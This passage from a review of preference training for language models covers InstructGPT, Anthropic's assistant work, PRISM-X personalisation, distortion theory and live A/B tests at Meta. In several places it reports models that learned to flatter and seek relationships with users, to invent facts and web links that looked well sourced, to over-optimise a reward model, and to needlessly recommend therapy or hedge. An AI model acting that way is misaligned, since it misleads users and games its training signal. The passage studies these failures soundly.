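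Fine-tuning on more examples did not help when the examples were unlike customers' requests. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, and both models did slightly worse than the one trained on 13,000 prompts. The collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering, but those two tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

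### Better at following instructions, worse at sticking to the source

The contractors also recorded whether each answer had specific faults. InstructGPT followed the instruction more often than GPT-3 and kept more often to explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs. It also invented facts less often on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text.

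The comparison with the supervised model is less favorable to the preference-trained one. OpenAI's January 2022 blog post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gave results for all three kinds of model, averaged over several sizes.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised | InstructGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with invented facts (lower is better) | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| Answers suitable for a customer assistant | 81% | 88% | 90% |
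| TruthfulQA score | 22% | 21% | 41% |

In the paper, InstructGPT's rate of invention is 21%, slightly higher than in the post. By either figure, preference training at least doubled the supervised model's rate. It also doubled the score on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. The description "more truthful" is therefore correct about repeating misconceptions but wrong about inventing information.

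It is unclear why invented information increased. The supervised model may have written shorter answers, which have fewer places for a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that, in a separate toxicity test, it sometimes wrote very short or broken text. The raters' priorities may also have contributed, because the researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data. For the final evaluation, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases, and the raters still preferred InstructGPT.

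A model can also pick up habits from the instructions given to raters. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately, followed by a list of the factors involved. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably be obliterated, and suspected that the model hedged because they had asked raters to reward humility about uncertain facts. The model also had difficulty with several constraints at once, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

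### Raters who had supplied no training data

Raters might prefer a model because it has learned the quirks of the people who trained it. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with a second group of contractors who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test the original raters had to pass. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters did.

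The researchers also divided their original raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72% of the time and those of the fifth group 70% of the time, so most of what they learned carried over to new raters.

This rules out overfitting to the particular raters whose preferences were used in training. But the new raters came from the same vendors and judged requests that other people had written, so the result doesn't show that the customers themselves were more satisfied.

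### Choosing replies during a conversation

Anthropic's early work came closer to ordinary use. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with models of up to 52 billion parameters. At each turn they saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from it. They knew what their requests meant because they had written them, but they were paid to come up with things to ask.

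Bai and colleagues started from a model that had learned to behave as if a prompt full of helpful example dialogues always came before the request. They considered this much closer to prompting than to supervised training, so the study had no supervised baseline in the usual sense. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the preference-trained models to the starting model. They also chose the best preference-trained model over professional writers hired to write high-quality replies about 57% of the time. The researchers advised caution about the 57% figure because the test might not represent real tasks and nobody was trying to make the model fail.

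The researchers had good reason to be careful. They and the crowdworkers agreed on the better reply only about 63% of the time, less than in OpenAI's projects. They had told the crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but hadn't expected them to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. Invented links made these replies look well sourced, though the crowdworkers could have exposed them in a few seconds by clicking. By contrast, the copying that raters rewarded in the 2019 summary experiment had at least kept the summaries accurate.

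### Would good examples or a good prompt be enough?

Some researchers have argued that preference training is largely unnecessary. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples and used no preference training. People judged its answers at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. The researchers concluded that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to use with people.

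Those percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 won outright 57% of the time. A bigger problem is that LIMA and its opponents started from different pretrained models, and a better pretrained model can hide the effect of skipping a later training stage. *LIMA* is good evidence that a small set of excellent examples can improve a model's answers a lot, which fits InstructGPT's wins over the models trained on a million public examples.

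In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues went further and replaced fine-tuning with a prompt. They first compared the predictions of pretrained models with those of their fine-tuned versions, token by token. The predictions agreed at most positions and differed mostly in words that set the style. They then wrote URIAL, a fixed prompt with general instructions and three example exchanges. On their own test, pretrained models with this prompt matched or beat versions that had gone through supervised and preference training.

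A language model scored those answers, and the result has not held up well elsewhere. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues found in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) that URIAL fell behind fine-tuned models on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, especially when the pretrained model was strong. Agreement on most tokens is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because two answers to a medical question can share nearly every word but have opposite meanings if only one includes "not".

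In the 2022 experiments, human raters had already compared preference-trained models with prompted ones. For InstructGPT, two of the researchers competed for an hour each to write the best prompt for GPT-3, using the reward model to pick the winner. Raters still preferred InstructGPT to the prompted model 71% of the time. Bai and colleagues started from a model that behaved as if prompted, and preference training improved it. But in one of their tests, on a set of programming problems, a code model with a couple of examples in its prompt slightly outperformed the same model after preference training. The preference data contained hardly any code, and most of the crowdworkers weren't programmers.

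A good prompt recovers part of the gain from preference training, and sometimes all of it when the task lies outside the preference data. When people judged answers to open-ended requests, though, they preferred those from preference-trained models.

### What the open recipes show

Developers of open models publish the intermediate versions, so readers can see what each training stage contributes. *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for the 8-billion-parameter model after supervised training and again after DPO. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from about 12% to about 33%. Its score on IFEval, which uses programs to check whether an answer obeys instructions about its form, rose from about 73% to 81%. Its score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, stayed at about 29%, and its average on safety tests fell from about 93% to 87%.

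The pattern resembles InstructGPT's: the model clearly improved at following instructions and its answers were preferred more often, but it improved little or not at all in what it could recall. Here, though, a language model rather than people labelled the preference pairs, and another language model judged the AlpacaEval answers. The largest gain, on AlpacaEval, therefore shows that training on one language model's choices produces answers that another rates more highly. The IFEval result is more reliable because a program can check the answers, although it checks only their form.

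None of these comparisons separates the effect of contrasting two answers from the benefit of seeing more good answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues separated them in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) by training the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B on pairs of answers from two much smaller models. They labelled the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. Imitating such weak answers can make a stronger model worse, but preference training on the pairs improved the model enough to match the finished Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks.

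This is the clearest evidence that comparisons teach something that examples don't. A model trained only on the 3-billion-parameter model's answers learns to write like a weaker model, but if it sees each answer beside a worse one, it can learn what makes an answer better and write answers that improve on both. The developers of Olmo 3 adopted this method in 2025 and reported that further imitation of a strong model's answers had stopped helping.

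No person chose between any of these answers, though, and the scores came from benchmarks. The experiment supports training on pairs as a technique, but it didn't test whether training on people's choices improves answers for people. The early experiments with human raters remain the better source of direct evidence on that.

### Are comparisons better than ratings?

People are more consistent when they compare answers than when they score them, as Ziegler and colleagues also found in early trials. But recording only which answer won discards how strongly the rater preferred it.

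Comparing ratings with pairwise preferences as training data requires both kinds of judgment on the same answers. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues took a dataset in which people had already rated each answer, and had people compare the same answers in pairs and say how much better the winner was. They then trained reward models on each kind of data. The two kinds worked about equally well, provided that training on the comparisons used how strongly people preferred the winner. A reward model trained on both did best.

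The reward models were tested mainly on a benchmark, so small differences between them may not matter to users. Still, the result suggests that careful ratings contain much the same information as pairwise comparisons, so a developer who already has such ratings need not collect comparisons.

### Which pairs carry the gain?

The choice of preference pairs seems to matter more than the format or the training algorithm. Ivison, Wang and colleagues varied the components of preference training one at a time in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). Switching from DPO to PPO improved results by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks. Better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%.

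Collecting new comparisons as a model improves helps, because its answers stop resembling the ones people judged earlier and the old comparisons become a poorer guide. Bai and colleagues tested this with two training runs that used the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons between answers from the starting model. The other used an even mixture of those, comparisons from an intermediate stage, and comparisons between answers from models that had already had preference training. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. Good answers are also harder to tell apart, and the team's final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on the oldest data and 67% on the newest.

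Fresh comparisons may not be necessary for simple tasks. Ziegler and colleagues found that they made no difference when the goal was a cheerful or descriptive style. For summaries, however, raters preferred the model trained on fresh comparisons about 65% of the time.

Researchers disagree somewhat about which answer in the pair matters more. Pan, Cai and colleagues argued in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) that the quality of the chosen answer matters most, while the quality of the rejected one has little effect. This is compatible with the success of pairs from two weak models, because a model can learn something from a chosen answer worse than its own, even if it can learn more from a better one.

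A model can learn bad habits when its preference pairs contain few good replies. To make their model harmless, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers try to provoke bad behaviour and pick the more harmful of two replies. The data therefore showed the model what to avoid, but contained few examples of thoughtful replies to worrying requests. Early versions learned to recommend therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team partly fixed this by using more prompts from the helpfulness data, and concluded that they should have asked people to pick the best reply instead of the worst.

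### Preferences beside checkable answers and rubrics

Training on checkable answers has replaced much of the preference training in mathematics and code, while some developers still use preferences for requests with no single right answer. In Tülu 3 8B, training on checkable answers raised the average score by less than a point, compared with about four points for DPO. Developers have since used far more computation on checkable rewards, so this ratio is weak evidence about later models.

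Rubrics, lists of requirements that a good answer should meet, fall between the two. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), turned each instruction into a checklist. A language model, helped by small programs where possible, scored candidate answers against the checklist, and those scores determined which answer in a pair counted as better. The researchers used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already had preference training. It was the only method they tried that improved the model on all five benchmarks, and it raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard by 3 points.

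A friendly, full-page answer to the ibuprofen question would fail a checklist however much a rater enjoyed it. A checklist could also penalise invented facts directly, which an overall choice between two answers does not. But writing a checklist requires knowing what belongs on it. In that study a language model wrote the checklists, and the largest tests of the results also relied on language models as judges.

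## Do the people who gave the preferences like the result, and does one model suit them all?

People tend to like a model trained on their own ratings, but the gain is modest when the starting model has already been trained on preferences. Tailoring the model to each person adds very little more. The best evidence comes from PRISM-X, an experiment in which Kirk and colleagues brought back people who had rated answers about two years earlier and let them talk to models trained on those ratings.

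The PRISM-X participants wrote their own prompts, unlike most paid raters. But they weren't quite ordinary users, because the researchers paid them £12 an hour and suggested what to talk about.

### Four models, side by side

The training ratings came from the earlier PRISM project. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 8,011 conversations with 68,371 scored responses, or about 46 per person. Each score is linked to a profile of the person who gave it. Most preference datasets do not record who made each choice, so they cannot be used to train a model for an individual.

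Each participant in PRISM-X compared four models:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as Meta released it.
- The pooled model was the same Llama after further training with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings.
- The individual model learned from the same ratings, but the training also took account of who had given each one.
- The prompted model had no extra training. Its instructions described the user.

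The individual model learns a small set of weights for each person. These weights mix a shared bank of vectors into ten "soft tokens", lists of numbers placed in front of the prompt as if they were words. Training adjusts the weights, the bank and the language model together. Part of the loss uses the person's own tokens and the rest uses a generic set, so the model can also answer people it has no ratings from.

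The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the prompted model. Each version used Llama with either 8 or 70 billion parameters, and its instructions contained basic facts about the participant, such as age and employment, either alone or with a summary of the participant's past conversations and preferences.

Of the original 1,500 people, 530 took part. They were born in 52 countries, though 42% were born in the UK or the US. Each had four rounds of conversation: one about anything, one about their values, one about something controversial, and one about their emotional wellbeing, a topic the original study had not assigned. In each round they typed one opening prompt, saw an unnamed reply from each of the four models in random positions, and picked their favourite. They then talked to all of them for at least two minutes before ranking the models, rating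 them from 0 to 100, and saying how much they would pay for a weekly subscription.

### A clear gain from pooling, a tiny one from tailoring

| Model | First choice after one reply | Win rate against the generic model, after talking | Rating compared with generic | Weekly bid compared with generic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | 31.8% | 59% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 58% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
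| Generic | 22.0% | – | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 43% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

The generic model had already received preference training, so these figures measure only a further gain. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the pooled model's 58% corresponds to a gap of about 0.3, compared with about 1.0 between InstructGPT and its supervised baseline. The tasks and models were different, but a second round of preference training should produce a smaller gain than the first.

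The individual model barely beat the pooled one, with an estimated win rate of 51%, plus or minus 2 points. Participants rated it 1.5 points higher, a difference that is statistically detectable but too small to matter much, and bid ten cents more for it. Almost all of the improvement came from training on everybody's ratings together. The improvement also carried over to the conversations about emotional wellbeing.

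The bids are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers' instructions told bidders that a high enough bid would buy a subscription at cost, but the researchers explained afterwards that they couldn't supply any. About 18% of the bids were zero, and the average was $2.96.

People's behaviour during the conversations was only weakly related to their stated preferences. They wrote about 13 more characters (two or three words) per conversation to the individual model than to the generic one. They did not write detectably more to the pooled model than to the generic one, despite preferring it. Ratings and bids agreed on the top model 72% of the time, but measures of behaviour agreed with stated preferences only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for two random picks from four models. Participants were instructed to talk to every model, which left little room for their preferences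 to affect their behaviour.

### Longer, more specific and more flattering

Kirk and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to score the replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two fine-tuned models scored higher than the other two on specificity (by 0.46 points), sycophancy (0.50) and relationship-seeking (0.63), which means acting like a friend with shared experiences. They also wrote about 300 characters more per conversation.

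The researchers then estimated how much each trait was associated with a higher rating when the others stayed the same. A point of specificity went with 4.9 more rating points, a point of sycophancy with 2.3, a point of relationship-seeking with 1.1, and each 100 characters with 0.64. Multiplying each difference between the models by its association gives a rough breakdown of the fine-tuned models' advantage:

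| Trait | Difference × association | Rating points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specificity | 0.46 × 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Length | 3.0 × 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 × 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 × 1.1 | 0.7 |

These add up to about 6 points, compared with the fine-tuned models' average lead of about 7 points over the other two. The breakdown relies on correlations, because the researchers didn't vary the traits one at a time. Still, it suggests that the gain is mixed. Specificity, which the researchers define as concrete and tailored content, is close to relevance. But more than a quarter of the 6 points is associated with flattery and friendliness, which people liked in a short chat but which may not serve them later.

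Length deserves separate treatment, because it predicted first choices strongly. The generic model's opening replies averaged 306 characters and the fine-tuned models' 355, a difference of about eight words. An extra 100 characters made a reply 1.57 times as likely to be the favourite. Holding length constant shrinks the advantage over the generic model a lot:

| Advantage over the generic model | Individual | Individual, same length | Pooled | Pooled, same length |
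| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | 1.46 times as often | 1.14 | 1.31 times as often | 1.02 |
| Ranked best after talking | 1.70 times as often | 1.19 | 1.60 times as often | 1.19 |
| Rating | 5.8 points | 3.3 points | 4.3 points | 2.5 points |

At equal length, the pooled model loses its lead in first choices, but the individual model keeps a small one. Kirk and colleagues conclude that tailoring brings benefits beyond longer text. The evidence for this is thin, because the two fine-tuned models have exactly the same remaining advantage in the rankings people gave after talking to the models.

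Like Arena's style adjustment, the correction may also remove some useful detail. After a whole conversation, it is also unclear whether more text made people like the model, because people may keep talking to a model they already like and so get more text from it.

Length also partly explains the prompted model's poor result. Its opening replies were the shortest, at 262 characters, and at equal length people chose them about as often as the generic model's, so the profile in the prompt neither helped nor hurt the first impression. Using a larger model didn't help either, as participants rated the 70-billion-parameter version about 6 points lower than the smaller one. The researchers had not optimised the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with stronger models, so the result is weak evidence against the custom instructions and memory features of commercial products.

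### Simulated users recover the ranking but not the person

Researchers usually test personalised models on simulated users, because real ones are expensive. Kirk and colleagues checked whether simulated users can stand in for real ones by having GPT-4o play each participant, based on the person's profile and description of how an AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

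Both versions produced overall model scores that correlated with the human ones at 0.98 or more. However, there were only four models to rank, and the version that read the real conversations still put the pooled model ahead of the individual one. That version identified the participant's favourite only 40% of the time. The version with its own conversations did so 32% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. By comparison, participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

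Some of the errors came from the order in which the models were listed, not from differences in taste. When GPT-4o held the conversations, it ranked the first model in its list best 45% of the time and the last one only 7%. Humans ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. The researchers shuffled the order, so this bias cancelled out in the averages, but it still distorted many individual judgments.

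The simulated users also talked differently from real ones. They praised the assistant far more, scoring 3.4 for sycophancy against 1.2 for people. They tended to talk about topics such as remote work and universal basic income, while real participants also brought up abortion and immigration. The models became more flattering when real users did, but slightly less flattering when simulated users did. A simulation like this one may be good enough to compare models overall, but it isn't good enough for personalising them, because it doesn't represent individual people accurately.

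### Raters split over length more often than over errors

Even the most popular model in PRISM-X was the first choice in under a third of trials. This is partly because people choose inconsistently, but they also want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why raters disagree, using two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several raters had judged each pair of answers. They counted a pair as split if raters disagreed about which answer was better, and left out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Raters split on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater on each side thought their choice was significantly better.

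The researchers then read samples of the split pairs and recorded likely causes, often more than one for each pair.

| Likely cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
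| Errors that raters missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

Refusals also divided people. In MultiPref, a fifth of the splits involved two answers that both declined the request in different ways.

Assigning causes to disagreements takes judgment, and the researchers agreed only moderately with one another. But if they are even roughly right, it is a mistake to treat every minority vote as an error, as developers commonly do when they keep only the majority's choice for each pair. Reward models trained on those choices scored the two responses in a split pair about as far apart as those in a pair everyone agreed on, and training on every individual vote didn't fix this. LLM judges behaved similarly. On MultiPref, a judge declared a winner for 73% of the pairs that people agreed on and 74% of those they disagreed on.

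Zhang and colleagues tried a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. It picked the preferred answer as accurately as an ordinary reward model and was better at detecting pairs that divide raters. Given one divisive pair and one that raters agreed on, it would identify the divisive one about 62% of the time on MultiPref, compared with 46% for an ordinary reward model and 50% for guessing. It is still not accurate enough to flag divisive pairs reliably.

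When a request has two reasonable readings, the model could ask which one the user meant. Preference data from LLM judges may discourage this. On ambiguous requests, an LLM judge gave clarifying questions an average score of 6.9 out of 10 and gave answers that covered several readings an average of 8.5.

### How a 60% majority can get 98% of the answers

Suppose 60% of users want short answers and 40% want long ones, and nothing in their prompts shows which group they belong to. As explained earlier, the best-fitting reward model puts short answers ahead by about 0.4. Assume that the starting model writes short and long answers equally often. With β = 0.1, the exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of a short answer by

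exp(0.405 / 0.1) ≈ 58

so the trained model writes short answers 98% of the time. A modest majority has become a near-monopoly. With a heavier penalty, β = 1, the share would be 60%.

The trained model would win about 55% of comparisons with the starting model, and its developer would report an improvement. That would be true only for the majority. The starting model gave all users the length they wanted half the time. The trained model almost always gives the majority the length they want, but gives the other 40% theirs in only 2% of answers.

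Always writing short answers makes sense if the model can't tell the groups apart, because it satisfies 60% of people, while writing them 60% of the time would satisfy only 52%. But the average win rate doesn't show that the model satisfied one group more by satisfying the other less.

### What pooled comparisons can't show: how much people care

Serving the majority can also lower the average benefit. Suppose the 40% in the same example need the detail, so they get a benefit of 1 from a long answer and nothing from a short one, while the 60% get 0.35 from a short answer and nothing from a long one. The average benefit is then 0.40 if everyone receives long answers and 0.21 if everyone receives short ones.

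Comparisons contain some information about strength of feeling, because people who care less choose less consistently. Say that a person picks A over B with probability

σ(k · (u(A) − u(B)))

where u is that person's benefit from an answer and k is how sharply people choose. Take k = 4.6, which means that someone with the largest possible difference in benefit picks the better answer 99% of the time. The minority then chooses long answers 99% of the time, and the majority chooses short ones 83% of the time. Short answers win

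0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.504

of all comparisons. That is barely a majority, but with the KL penalty small enough, pooled training still moves almost entirely to short answers and gives up nearly half of the available benefit.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analysed how bad this can get. They define distortion as the best average benefit that any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average benefit that the trained model does achieve, for the worst possible mix of users. In the example the ratio is 0.40 / 0.21, or 1.9. They proved that if each person supplies only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no training method can guarantee a distortion lower than

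(k / 2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

For k = 4.6 this is 2.34. Collecting more comparisons from more people doesn't help, because populations with very different needs can produce exactly the same choices.

RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, have a weaker guarantee than that. If training doesn't limit how far the model can move from its starting point, RLHF's worst case for k = 4.6 is above 2.34 and at most about 5.5. With such a limit, the worst case can grow exponentially with k.

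The proof uses three answers. Almost everyone loves answer C, most people get a little out of A, and only a tiny minority find B useful. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, so the reward model mostly learns how A and B fare against it. B can do slightly better than A in those comparisons because its few supporters choose it so firmly, and the reward model therefore scores B above A. The starting model almost never writes C, and training can't move it far enough to write C often. That leaves A and B, and training favors B, which helps hardly anyone.

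A different method, Nash learning from human feedback, avoids that problem by not using scores. It aims for a model that no other permitted model would beat in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion never exceeds the 2.34 limit for this k, with or without a restriction on movement. But it can't measure how strongly people prefer an answer either, and in the example with two lengths it would also lead to short answers.

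These worst cases depend on several assumptions. The theory measures benefits to different people on a common scale from 0 to 1, assumes the same k for everyone, and treats each prompt separately, as if the model could learn the ideal mix of answers for every one. The exponential result also requires the compared answers to differ greatly from what the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues do not settle what happens when the starting model writes the compared answers itself, as is common. PRISM's participants rated answers from 21 other models, which is closer to the conditions for the exponential result, yet training on those ratings improved Llama for the people who gave them. The proofs show that pooled training offers no strong guarantee for a divided population, but they do not show that it usually serves one badly.

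The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, which also fits one set of scores to everyone's votes. Its top-ranked model could in principle be less useful on average than a lower-ranked one.

### Would a model for each person solve the problem?

Personalisation seems the obvious solution. In the example with two lengths, a model tailored to each user's taste could satisfy everyone instead of 60%. Personalisation also uses information that pooled training discards, because several comparisons from one person can reveal a pattern that the same number from different people would not.

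People also seem to want personalisation. Among participants' descriptions of how an AI should behave, the share mentioning personalised guidance rose from 42% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. Participants found it more acceptable for an AI to learn from ratings or written instructions (an average of 74 on a scale from 0 to 100) than to infer things without asking, from demographics, chat history, psychological traits or a camera (an average of 52).

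So the 51% win rate over the pooled model is disappointing. One explanation is that the participants' tastes were less opposed than those in the example, and most may simply have wanted replies that were a bit longer and more specific. Kirk and colleagues suggest another, that the pooled model already adapts to people through their prompts. Someone who writes a terse factual question or three paragraphs about a divorce has already shown a good deal about the reply they want.

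The method may also have failed to learn differences that did exist. Forty-six scores per person is not much data, especially when people's ratings and rankings of the same four conversations disagreed on the favourite nearly a third of the time. The models in the original study were also told to keep replies under 50 words, which would have hidden much of the disagreement over length that Zhang and colleagues found to be common. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it is weak evidence about what personalisation could do with more data or a larger model. It is fairly good evidence that, for people like these, a developer should first collect ratings from a varied group and pool them.

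The participants all used English, 63% described themselves as white, and only 14 of the 530 came from Asia outside the Middle East. A pooled model that suits this group about as well as a tailored one may therefore not suit everyone else.

For many of the most common disagreements, an instruction in the prompt is a simpler fix than a personal model. The user in the ibuprofen example typed "Two sentences, please", which settles the length of that answer without any record of past ratings. Instructions also handle cases that a profile would get wrong, since the same person may want two sentences about a painkiller and two pages about a mortgage. But they only work for preferences that people know they have and think to mention. A model trained on a user's ratings can pick up some of the others, though it can also pick up that the user likes being told they are right.

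## What happens when preference-trained models are tested on live users?

Live tests mostly find small increases in the behaviour the developer trained for. In four deployments with published A/B tests, people clicked on more ads, chatted more with AI characters, repeated fewer searches and left more heart emojis. Only the ad test isolates what training on comparisons adds to a supervised model, and none of the four tests measured whether users were better off afterwards.

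Live tests avoid a weakness of PRISM-X, where the researchers paid participants and told them to talk to every model. Users of a real product come for their own reasons and can leave when they like. But the companies that build these products also run the tests and decide which results to publish, and three of the four deployments are Meta's.

### Ads trained on clicks

Meta's Text Generation tool uses a language model to suggest variations on an advertiser's text. The advertiser can edit the suggestions, ignore them or run up to five versions of the ad, and Meta's system then favours the versions that perform best.

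In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used old advertising data in which advertisers had written several texts for an otherwise identical ad. They paired these texts and labelled the one with the higher click rate (clicks divided by views) as preferred. Each label summarises the separate reactions of thousands of Facebook users, rather than anyone's direct choice between two ads. The researchers trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on about 7 million pairs, then used its scores to train a language model, AdLlama, with PPO.

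The labels are still noisy. Suppose 3.0% of viewers would click on one text in the long run and 3.2% on another. With 2,000 views each, the minimum the researchers accepted, the second would get more clicks only about 64% of the time. The reward model picked the text with more clicks in about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a ten-week test in early 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States to AdLlama or to the supervised model they had made it from. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click rate 6.7% higher in relative terms (p = 0.0296). A click rate of 3%, for example, would rise to 3.2%, or from 300 to 320 clicks per 10,000 views.

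The estimated increase in click rate was 6.7%, but the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 13%. The estimate adjusts for differences between advertisers, such as their earlier click rates. Without those adjustments, the rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, an increase of 13%.

### Why the ad test has the cleanest baseline

AdLlama and the model it was tested against both started as the smallest version of Llama 2 Chat and were trained to imitate the same curated ads. Only AdLlama was then trained on comparisons. By contrast, CharacterFlywheel's tests compare each release with an earlier preference-trained one, SearchLLM's reward did not come from comparisons alone, and the test of heart emojis added another kind of signal.

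Meta had already given Llama 2 Chat general preference training, so the test measures only what training on comparisons of ads adds to a model that writes ads. The supervised model's training data also didn't include which ads had attracted clicks. Training it to imitate only the most-clicked ads might have produced some of the same improvement.

AdLlama has two groups of users, the advertisers who work with it and the Facebook users who read its output. Advertisers given AdLlama created 18.5% more ad variations (about 19.9 each, versus 16.8) but did not create more ads. This suggests they found more of its output worth using.

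The extra variations may also explain some of the increase in clicks. They give Meta's system more versions of an ad to choose from, so the best version could do better even if AdLlama's average suggestion was no better than the supervised model's. But the click rate covers all the ads of the relevant type that an advertiser created during the test, including any with only human-written text, which would dilute the effect. The test therefore measures the benefit of offering advertisers a better tool more directly than it measures the quality of each suggestion.

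Clicks are a proxy even for advertisers, who usually want sales or sign-ups. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, but purchases are so rare that they are a much noisier signal. A click shows only that the ad caught the reader's interest. An ad with a misleading promise could attract clicks and count as an improvement in this test even if it disappointed everyone who followed the link.

### Characters trained to be engaging

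Click rate suits the purpose of an ad, but people who chat with an AI character for fun have no obvious task to complete. Developers of these characters therefore often measure engagement, meaning how often and how much people use the product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta launched the product publicly in July 2024 and released eight more versions by the following spring.

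Trained annotators read a conversation, or held one themselves, and picked the more engaging of two replies. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, which supplied the main reward in reinforcement learning. They also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but used those predictions only to help select example answers.

For each release, Nie and colleagues ran a seven-day A/B test against the version then in use, typically with 10% of traffic on each side. They measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of the days on which a person used the product. Depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used it at all.

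| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate according to the reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.05% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) | 68.1% |
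| 15 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight releases raised engagement. Seven raised breadth and seven raised depth, but only six raised both, because version 8 lowered breadth and version 12 lowered depth. Allowing for the margins of error, five releases clearly raised breadth and five clearly raised depth.

Depth can mislead because it leaves out people who never used the product. Suppose 50 of 100 people send 10 messages each. If a better model leads ten more people to send 2 messages each, the total rises from 500 to 520, but the average per person who chats falls from 10 to 8.7. This effect probably doesn't explain version 12's result, since its breadth hardly changed.

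### One failed release and many simultaneous changes

According to the reward model, version 12 should have been the best release, with a win rate of 70.7% on conversations from real users. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too heavily for the reward model's scores, and decided to keep future win rates below 65%. Their results give little support for that limit, because version 11 had already exceeded it with large gains on both measures, and version 14 later reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth.

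The gap in win rate between prompt sources is a warning sign that fits the results better. The reward model gave version 12 a win rate of only 43.7% on conversations that the company had collected internally, so its win rate depended heavily on where the prompts came from. The gap was about 3 points for version 11 and 11 points for version 14. But one failure isn't enough to establish that a large gap predicts failure.

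The releases are even weaker evidence of what preference training contributed, because Meta changed several things at once. Version 9 introduced image generation on request, and Nie and colleagues attribute that version's entire 1.7% gain in breadth to this feature. In version 10, the characters began to offer images unprompted, which the researchers call the main driver of engagement. Other releases included new example answers, fixes for refusals and changes to emoji use.

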